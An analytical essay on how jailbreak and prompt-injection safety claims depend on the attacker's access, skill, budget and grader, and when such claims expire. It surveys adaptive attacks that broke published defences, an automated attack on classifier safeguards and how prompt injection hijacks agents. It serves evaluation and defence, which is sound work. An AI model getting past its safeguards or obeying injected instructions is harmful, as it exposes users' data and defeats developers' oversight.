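# Safety claims that depend on attacker strength, and when they expire

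## What a safety claim says about the attacker

AI developers safeguard their models by training them to refuse harmful requests, filtering what users send and what the models return, limiting who may use the strongest versions, and monitoring AI agents while they work. Some users try to get past these safeguards, and a technique that succeeds is called a jailbreak. Before a release, developers therefore pay or invite people to attack the safeguards, then publish the results as evidence that the model is safe enough to offer. This evidence goes out of date, and its strength depends on who attacked the safeguards, with what tools and for how long, and on who decided whether an attack had worked.

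Such evidence forms part of a larger argument called a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind research plan, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. In practice, that means safe enough for some stated use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) require the developer to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a set "deployment window" stays below a threshold, for example 0.1%. Extending the window requires a new assessment.

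Much of the evidence about misuse is a claim that "no universal jailbreak was found". A universal jailbreak is one technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse, not just a single question. In a typical example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, reported that an external bug bounty (a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws) had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". Stating the hours makes the claim more informative, but a reader still can't tell how skilled the participants were, what they could see of the safeguards, who judged their submissions, or how long the result should count. The announcement then reported that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, had "made progress towards one" in a brief testing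 window. Both results can be true because they concern different attackers.

### The full form of the claim

An indexed claim is a safety claim that names the attacker against whom it holds. Written out, it has this form:

> Safeguard S on system M fails with probability at most p against attackers with access A, skill K and budget B, as scored by grader G, until date or event X.

| Part | Meaning | In the announcement of 9 June 2026 |
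|---|---|---|
| S | The protective measure and the requests it should stop | Classifiers (separate AI systems that detect misuse), here for cybersecurity |
| M | The model with everything around it | Claude Fable 5 |
| p | The highest failure probability claimed | None for universal jailbreaks |
| A | What the attacker can see and change | Not stated for the bounty |
| K | The attacker's skill and tools | Bounty participants, outside testers and UK AISI, with no description of their skill |
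| B | Time, money, queries, computing power and data | Over 1,000 hours in the bounty |
| G | The person or model that decides whether an attack succeeded | Not stated |
| X | The expiry condition, after which the claim no longer counts until someone tests it again | None |

The kinds of request belong under S because developers defend against some far more strongly than others. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes jailbreaking one model in about five hours for biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

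M needs the same care. SC Media's report on the Fable 5 launch lists a failed 20-hour attempt by 10a Labs to create ransomware using Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, behind Fable's safeguards. The safeguards may have held, or the weaker model may not have been capable enough. Only the first explanation would also apply to Fable.

A safety claim needs to specify whether the probability p is per attempt, per attacker, or per period of deployment, because these can differ greatly. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

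An attacker's access can range from sending queries and reading replies to holding the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model. A filter on the developer's servers doesn't stop an attacker who runs their own copy, and the developer can't recall copies that have been downloaded.

Skill is harder to specify. The attacker may be a person, an AI system working for a person, or the safeguarded model itself, as when an AI agent tries to slip past its monitor. In a test, a red team of people or AI systems plays the attacker and tries to make the safeguard fail. When the red team plays the safeguarded model, the test is called a control evaluation. What a test shows depends heavily on whether the red team uses static attacks, which come from a fixed list of known attacks, or adaptive attacks,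 which it designs and adjusts for the particular defence. In a static test reported in the Fable announcement, an outside partner tried harmful single-message cybersecurity requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. This is good evidence about people who copy techniques from the internet, but weak evidence about anyone who studies Fable's classifiers for a month.

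Budget is the easiest part to state, and some testers now state it in dollars. FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, ran the same automated toolkit against four leading models in July 2026 and estimated what an attacker using it would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5 the answer was $58. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the toolkit found none, and FAR.AI put the likely cost of finding one this way above $14,000. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. This comes close to a full indexed claim: it has systems, a tool, a price, a threshold for success and a date. FAR.AI also named the attacker it had in mind, a low-effort one, and warned that for some models real expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. (Evaluators of security products such as smart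 cards have long folded time, expertise and equipment into a single rating, the attack potential.)

FAR.AI set the three-quarters threshold itself. Anthropic's footnote to the June announcement defines a universal jailbreak as anything that lets a user interact with the model as if its safeguards were absent. A technique that worked on 60% of requests would not count as universal under FAR.AI's threshold, but it might under Anthropic's definition.

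### What a failed attack proves

Suppose a red team makes n attempts and every one fails. The true success rate need not be zero. It only has to be low enough that n failures in a row would be unsurprising. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of n straight failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

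(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the bound on p is about 3/n. After a hundred failed attempts, the bound is about 3%.

According to SC Media, the public bounty for Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts and no universal jailbreak, and a private one drew 2,000 submissions and no jailbreak of any kind. The formula gives upper bounds on the success rates of 0.003% for the public bounty and 0.15% for the private one. At a rate of 0.003%, a million attempts would still produce about 30 successes. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

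But the attempts were surely not independent. Five hundred variations on one idea are closer to one attack than to five hundred. If the 100,000 attempts amounted to 200 separate lines of attack (an invented figure), n is 200 and the bound is 1.5%, five hundred times looser. The count of zero successes also depends on what the organisers treated as a success. Participants in the public bounty found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses.

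Sampling is a worse problem than either of these, because more attempts don't fix it. The bound covers only attackers like those who took part. If none of them knew a certain method, their failures provide no evidence about that method, no matter how many times they failed. UK AISI has reported an automated attack that succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, an earlier defence of the same family. That defence had withstood over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming with only one fully successful attack. The red-teaming results are still a fair record of what those people could do, but they gave no indication of whether the automated attack would succeed.

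Clymer and colleagues therefore make it an explicit premise of a safety case that the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with the people and AI systems it represents. They also note that users may collectively spend more effort on jailbreaks than the evaluators did. Shah and colleagues propose to compensate by giving the red team advantages that a real attacker would lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version of the system with looser thresholds. The margin is how much stronger the tested attacker is than the attacker named in the claim. If the margin is wide, a failed attack is some evidence that weaker, untested attackers would also fail, but it doesn't rule out a method that nobody on the red team thought of.

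Failed attacks are still useful evidence. Most people who would misuse a model are probably no better at it than bounty participants, and a safeguard that stops them reduces misuse. But these failures don't support the conclusion that the safeguard would stop an exceptional attacker.

### When the grader is wrong

Someone has to decide whether an attack worked, and people disagreed about this publicly in Fable 5's first week. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after launch and that Anthropic said it was not a real one. Amazon researchers then reported a bypass through which the model identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded on 12 June with an export control order that led Anthropic to switch the model off for all customers. Anthropic's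 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classed the bypass as minor because weaker models could do the same things. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the researchers' report, called the result "the model working as intended", in remarks quoted on Simon Willison's weblog. Throughout the dispute, Anthropic could truthfully repeat that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but this did not settle whether the reported attacks had worked.

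Graders also make plain mistakes once everyone agrees on the definition. Large tests produce far more replies than people can read, so testers commonly use a language model as the grader. The attack success rate they publish is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which that grader says the attack worked. Two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and the false-positive rate is the share of real failures that it marks as successes. Then:

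observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed, a true success rate of 2%. A grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3% will catch 18 of those successes and wrongly count about 29 of the 980 failures as successes. The report will show about 47 successes, or 4.7%, which is more than double the true rate, and most of the attempts counted as successes will be failures.

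Anyone who knows the two error rates can run the formula backwards:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here the corrected rate is (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.02, which matches the 2% given at the start. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction, which goes back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate the error rates on a calibration set of known answers and then publish the corrected rate with a confidence interval.

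The interval matters because, when true successes are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate in the example were 4%, the same observed 4.7% would imply a true rate of 0.9%; if it were 2%, the true rate would be 3.1%. Estimating the false-positive rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 human-labeled failed attacks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable with a weak grader, one that marks real successes and real failures as successes at similar rates, because the denominator is then small.

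For a safety claim, the dangerous grading error is missing a successful attack, because this makes the reported success rate too low. If a grader misses half the successes and has no false positives, a true rate of 2% is reported as 1%. Testers often guard against false positives instead. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 across 7,826 harmful requests, a panel of three models judged every apparent success again. This removes false positives but can't recover successes that the first grader marked as failures, because the panel reviewed only apparent successes.

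Misses also loosen the 3/n bound. If the grader catches only a fraction s of successes, then n attempts with no reported success bound the true rate at 3/(n × s). A hundred attempts before a grader who misses half give 6% in place of 3%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) concerns customer transactions and not jailbreaks, but the arithmetic is the same: the automated grader there recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns, which as a value of s would push the bound to 15%. And when nobody has measured s, the paper argues, a reported rate of 0% gives no bound at all. (Tests of watermarks add another job for the grader, who must also judge whether the altered text is still any good.)

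### Three ways a claim lapses

A claim can be correct on the day of the test and stop being a reason for confidence later.

Attackers improve as they learn, get better tools, and read what others publish. The draft severity scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic released after the Fable dispute scores how easily someone can obtain a technique, from months of specialist work at one end to public knowledge at the other. A single post can make a specialist technique public overnight, sharply reducing the skill needed to beat a safeguard that hasn't changed.

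The protected model can also become more dangerous, so that each successful attack does more harm. If p stays at one in a thousand but a success does ten times the harm, the expected harm is ten times as large. (A proper estimate needs a model of uplift, the extra help that a success gives an attacker.) Anthropic gave this reason when it widened Fable 5's biology safeguards. For earlier models it had blocked a narrow set of requests related to bioweapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough, partly because models had become better at real scientific work.

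The severity of a failure can also fall over time, as an example from Anthropic's draft scale shows. A jailbroken model that found the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021 would have given an attacker something no other tool could. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output scores zero. A severity rating therefore needs a date, just as a success rate does. This will matter for the shared scale that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

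Finally, the system or its use changes. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Fable 5 that returned on 1 July was therefore a different system from the one the bounty participants attacked, and probably a stronger one. US government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. The June sentence now describes a model that Anthropic has replaced twice.

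The testers changed as well. UK AISI, which had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in June, reportedly had no pre-release access to Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, called it the first such omission for an Anthropic model. After that change, the same statement that "no universal jailbreak was found" would be a weaker claim.

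A developer can write some of these events into X in advance, because it decides when to train a stronger model, replace a classifier or open the system to new users. The developer gets no advance notice of what attackers are learning, so X also needs a calendar date.

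## Twelve jailbreak defences retested with stronger attackers

Repeating a test with a stronger attacker shows how much a good result depended on the attacker being weak. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did this for twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but in the retest, attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The paper, by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, was published at USENIX Security 2026.

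Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and others are meant to stop prompt injection, in which the user is usually the victim. In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and an AI agent that reads it on the user's behalf follows them, perhaps by sending the user's private files to a stranger. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this agent hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, attributes the weakness to the model receiving the developer's instructions and the outside data as a single input, with no firm boundary between them.

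### The defences and the attackers

Three of the twelve defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and RPO adds a protective string found by an optimiser. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, separate models that classify text as safe or unsafe. Data Sentinel and MELON depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspect text, and raises an alarm if the model doesn't repeat the word. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request, and flags any action the agent takes in both runs.

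Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the twelve defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office and travel tasks. The main attacker was an automated search in which a language model proposed attacks and revised them based on how the defended system reacted, with up to 800 queries in each scenario. Against the other four defences, they used an attacker model that was given the methods section of the paper describing the defence and learned by trial and error, in 32 sessions of five attempts for each target. For RPO they also used an optimiser that needs access to the model's weights. More than 500 people also competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 AgentDojo challenges, without knowing which defences, if any, they faced.

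| Defence | Type | Success of fixed attacks | Success of the search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | About 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | About 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Retraining | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% |

For PIGuard and MELON, both figures come from the retest's own runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The other fixed-attack figures are earlier AgentDojo results. Elsewhere in the retest, the learning attacker reached a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers, and attacks on RPO succeeded 96–98% of the time. PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but it also blocked legitimate work, reducing the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

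The choice of underlying model can make a defence look better than it is. AgentDojo's standard fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, so a defence that did nothing would have got a perfect score on that model. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence, 71% with MELON, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. These rates are well below 90%, but still far from secure. Nasr and colleagues expected that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

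As a group, people did better than the search. At least one competitor succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares many people with a single automated run. Only three competitors tried all 29 scenarios; the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The retest left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside data. Injected text can't change such a plan, so the attack would have failed by design in most of the chosen scenarios. These designs suit fewer tasks. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* still treated the designs' resistance to a strong adaptive attacker as an open question and set out a protocol for testing it. The retest also left out the classifiers that developers now run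 alongside their frontier models.

### Why the original tests misled

Many developers had tested their defences against a fixed list of attacks. The AgentDojo benchmark came only with fixed attacks. A defence trained on examples of known attacks may learn little more than to recognise those examples. MetaSecAlign appeared in July 2025, and its 2% attack success rate lasted about three months.

Other defences had been tested against attackers that adapt, but only weak ones. Data Sentinel reported missing almost nothing against simple adaptive attacks and an automated optimiser. The learning attacker got past it every time and made the protected model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. A claim that a defence survived adaptive attacks therefore means little without a description of how hard the attackers tried. *RAISED* (2026),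 which presents a later defence, ran an adaptive attack tool against it, and for most combinations of model and defence the tool never made any progress. The paper does not count this in the defence's favour, because a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and it limits its claim to fixed attacks.

Most of the original tests also lacked an attacker who knew how the defence worked. The retest measured how much that knowledge helped against MELON. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search succeeded 76% of the time even without information about MELON, and 95% of the time with access to MELON's paper and implementation.

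CAISI had seen a similar jump before the retest. The strongest known hijacking attack succeeded 11% of the time against an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Red teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used to develop it.

The gap is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack with the strongest adaptive one across several defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8%, and on a Llama model it rose by only 11.5 percentage points. So evaluators can't apply a standard multiplier to a fixed-attack score to get an adaptive one, and have to run the stronger attack.

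### Two studies that vary the attacker

The retest changed the attackers' methods, knowledge and budget together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. An older study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024, mostly at Scale AI), compared human and automated attacks on four defences built on a small Llama model, using the same 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Each of the six automated attacks had to succeed in a single message. The human attackers were experienced red teamers who could hold a conversation but had no access beyond an ordinary chat window. Up to three of them worked on each request, for 30 minutes each.

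People succeeded on more than 70% of requests against three of the four defences. Against one of these, LAT, they succeeded on 75.4%, while no single automated attack exceeded 5.8% and all six combined reached 10%. The gap was much smaller for DERTA, where the combined automated attacks reached 68.3% and people 87.9%. Against the fourth defence, a version of Circuit Breakers, the combined automated attacks reached 8.3% using single messages, and people reached 51.7% in conversation. In the 2025 retest, a learning attacker reached 100% against essentially the same method. The models and test requests may not match exactly, but such differences are unlikely to account for a range of 8.3% to 100%.

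Li and colleagues warned against reading their results as a direct comparison of human and automated attacks. The human attackers had more turns and cost far more, while some of the automated attacks had access to the model's internals. The grading also differed. A human attack counted as successful only if two people and a language model agreed that it had worked, which made the human figures conservative.

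*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a newer benchmark, offers a better-controlled comparison. It had three AI models attack one another in 21 scenarios, with 945 contests in total. The attacker had up to 15 attempts and could remember earlier ones, but the defender could not. On the first attempt, the success rate was 0% against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and 1% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over all 15 attempts, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively. (The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, gives slightly higher figures, 8.3% to 19.0%.) Both sets of rates come from the same recorded contests, so the only difference between them is how many attempts the attacker was allowed.

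Some of this increase would happen even if the attacker learned nothing. Each defender faced 315 first attempts, and none succeeded. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with a true success rate of almost 1% per attempt, which would give an attacker about a 13% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts. The initial 0% was therefore compatible with the later rates of 7.9% and 9.5%. To separate learning from repetition, Jain and colleagues ran a further test on three scenarios, where they prevented some attackers from seeing their earlier attempts. With the same limit of 15 attempts, attackers with a memory won 13 of 36 contests and those without won none.

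Memory also helps defenders. In another set of contests, letting the defender remember earlier attempts cut the attackers' success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. A provider that can link an attacker's attempts therefore has an advantage over one that treats each as new, and a claim about a defence should state whether the defence was tested with memory of earlier attempts.

### How strong should a test attacker be?

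One objection is that almost any defence fails against an attacker with unlimited time, and real attackers have limited time. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument well. Computer security specialists have long measured a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it, and asked whether an attacker with realistic resources could break it. An attack success rate doesn't capture this effort, because a model that complies at once and a model that complies on the tenth attempt both score 100%. On this view, a defence succeeds if it makes attacks take more effort than they are worth, even if a determined laboratory can break it.

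A weaker form of the objection is that a defence may still stop casual users. Nasr and colleagues accept this for filters, which they call useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

The objection is right about what to measure, but it doesn't save most of the twelve defences, because breaking them took few queries. In the scenarios where it succeeded, the search needed a median of 13 queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard.

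The less realistic assumption is that the attacker can see how the defended system responds to each attempt, as the search attacker could. Somebody who plants instructions on a web page usually can't watch a stranger's agent read them, but they can often open an account with the same product and practise on it.

A work factor measured with only one attack can mislead, because an attacker will choose whichever working attack needs the least compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that moving from the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model they tested raised the compute needed to reach 50% success twentyfold for the most compute-intensive attack, but less than threefold for the least intensive. A developer who tested only the most intensive attack would greatly overestimate the protection. Comparisons between studies are also unreliable because many evaluations let each attack keep its original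 budget, as *Fair ASR* (2026) notes.

Much of the disagreement goes away once each claim specifies the attacker. A filter can stop people who paste in published attacks and still fail against an automated search with 800 queries, and a buyer may reasonably want it just to stop the published attacks. Some recent work does specify the attacker. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, assumes an attacker who submits published prompts and has no access to the detector, and leaves adaptive attackers out of scope. This is a sensible first test, because a detector that misses known attacks doesn't need to be tested against stronger ones.

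FAR.AI's leaderboard takes the same approach. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind it, presents its fixed set of accessible attacks as a minimum standard. Failing it shows that a safeguard is weak, but passing it doesn't show that the safeguard is secure. The experts' roughly tenfold advantage over random search appeared only with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experts found no universal jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol either.

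Naming the attacker in a safety claim doesn't settle the whole dispute, because casual attackers can copy the attacks that skilled ones publish. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, 67% worked again on the model they had originally broken, and 12% worked on other models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful attack on each of 13 frontier models. Some families of attack also worked on other models and tasks, particularly when moved from more robust models to less robust ones. A claim that a defence stops casual users will therefore soon expire unless the developer quickly finds and blocks published attacks.

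Defences have also improved since the retest. By autumn 2026, attacks from that kind of human competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) then built a stronger automated attacker that succeeded again, and did so more often as the attacking model became more capable. The most robust model they tested resisted in 87% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 queries and in 66% at the full budget. They had switched off the protections outside the Gemini models, and they counted an attack as a success only if the model took one specific action, which was unrelated to the user's task but not necessarily harmful. These figures therefore measure how well a model ignores planted instructions and don't show how often real users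 would be harmed.

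## Classifier safeguards on frontier models, 2025 to 2026

The retest of twelve defences did not cover the classifiers that protect the largest commercial models. Anthropic and outside testers have repeatedly attacked one family of these classifiers since February 2025 and published the results. The main finding, that almost nobody finds a universal jailbreak, has barely changed since then, although the attackers, the classifiers and the definition of "universal" all have.

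### How the classifiers work

An input classifier reads the user's request and can block it before the main model answers. An output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it and can cut it off. In the original design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the output classifier stops many common universal jailbreaks and the input classifier catches attempts to get around the output classifier. An attacker has to get past both classifiers and the main model's training to refuse.

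Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and prohibited content, which permits recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude writes large numbers of sample requests and answers for each category, some in other languages or in the style of known jailbreaks, and the classifiers are trained on these. If a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can revise the constitution and retrain. A stricter classifier stops more attacks but also refuses more harmless chemistry questions, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without the refusal rate.

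### The tests of early 2025

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper, reports two tests with human attackers. The first was a two-month bug bounty on a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For a reward of up to $15,000, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single technique that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. The prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost a lot to run, so Anthropic built a cheaper version that refused less. In the second test, in February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack the new version for a week.

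This second test had eight questions, all about chemical weapons. The defence held for five days, but over the last two days four entrants got detailed answers to all eight. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid $55,000 in total.

The figure of one fully successful attack in 3,700 hours comes from this public test and depends on how Anthropic counted. The 3,700 hours cover only the 339 participants who got past at least one question; all 13,960 visitors together spent more than 10,000 hours. The single success leaves out the borderline jailbreak and two others that produced all eight answers but didn't meet the contest's criteria for universality, which wouldn't matter to an attacker who wanted the answers.

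The total hours spent by hundreds of people are also a poor guide to how long a successful attacker needs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports a later bounty on classifiers of the same generation guarding a newer model. Participants found four universal jailbreaks, and those who found them said they had needed 27 hours on average.

Two features of the public test made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a would-be weapon maker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it can investigate suspicious users and patch weaknesses.

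Anthropic wrote that the few jailbreaks that got past the classifiers should take far more effort to find, that new techniques might beat the system, and that developers should use other defences alongside it.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported how much the best defences had improved. The institute's red team had tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for the first system and more than seven hours for the second. The technology news site UKTN (2025) described this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

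The 40-fold ratio, however, compares the time needed to reuse a known attack with the time needed to discover a new one. On the first system, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public. On the second, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which took seven hours. Somebody given that jailbreak might need only minutes to use it. The improvement is still real, since most would-be attackers rely on public techniques, and the expert probably would not have spent seven hours if a public one had worked.

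The comparison also covers only one pair of systems, in one of the most heavily defended domains. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and saw much less progress for other kinds of request and at some other developers. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a standard science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies do on their defences, so there is no reason to expect another 40-fold gain every six months. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the same red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

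### Better classifiers and an automated attack

Anthropic's next classifiers judged each answer together with the request that produced it. In the production version, a check on the main model's internal activity uses very little compute, runs on all traffic, and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs in bounty programs. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and universal if it did so for all eight.

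| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Request and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production version is clearly cheaper. It added 3.5% as much computing cost as the last generation did, and in a month's trial on real traffic it flagged only 0.05% of queries. The evidence that it is also more robust is thinner than the table suggests. If it were no better than the last generation, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but they would still turn up one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as good as the two-stage version, one or none would be the result almost half the time. (Both figures treat the queries as independent, which flatters the evidence.)

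Stronger attackers did break the two-stage version. According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks against it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The zero in the table covers only the bounty's participants.

A much more public case followed a month later. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* presented a fully automated attack that relies only on whether each request was blocked, roughly what an ordinary customer can see. The attack on Constitutional Classifiers took about 660,000 queries and $330. UK AISI then tested the resulting jailbreak on harmful biology questions that had not been used to develop it, and scored the answers for specific technical details. The average score rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with some basic extra prompting. The attack on the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5 took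 about 800,000 queries and $210, and reached 75.6%.

Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak, and that the company knew of no earlier successful, fully automated attack of this kind. OpenAI confirmed something similar for its own classifier. Both companies developed countermeasures.

Beside these confirmations, UK AISI added two qualifications. Anthropic's system is designed to resist less skilled attackers, with less time and smaller query budgets, and this attack took months of research. The institute also ran the attack from accounts that were exempt from bans; on standard accounts, repeated flags would probably have led to one. (The second point appears in the note on OpenAI, but its wording covers the attack's development and execution generally.)

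Nothing that happened in 2026 changes what the 339 people in the public test achieved, so that part of the 2025 claim still holds. Anthropic's statement that successful jailbreaks would take far more effort to find also holds up, provided that effort includes the research. Even with UK AISI's help, a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack.

Thousands of hours of human effort did not represent what attackers in general could do. The 339 participants had about 300,000 chat interactions in total. The automated attack made more than twice as many queries for $330, so human hours were no longer a sensible measure of an attacker's budget.

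The test did not show whether classifiers and account bans together would have stopped the attack. If half of the 660,000 queries had raised a flag and the provider had closed each account after 100 flags (the half and the 100 are invented figures), the attacker would have used up 3,300 accounts. An organised criminal group might be able to get that many, but a lone amateur probably couldn't. UK AISI recommends monitoring that looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because a classifier that judges each exchange separately can't connect them.

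### The Fable 5 dispute

Claude Fable 5's classifiers guarded against cyberattacks as well as weapons. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, an export control order barred only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. Anthropic said in a statement that evening that the letter containing the order gave no details of the security concern, and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

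The concern turned out to be the bypass that Amazon's researchers had reported. Anthropic accepted that the technique had got past its classifiers but disputed that this mattered. The classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only into this margin or a little beyond it, narrow harmful if it unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. It rated Amazon's finding as minor.

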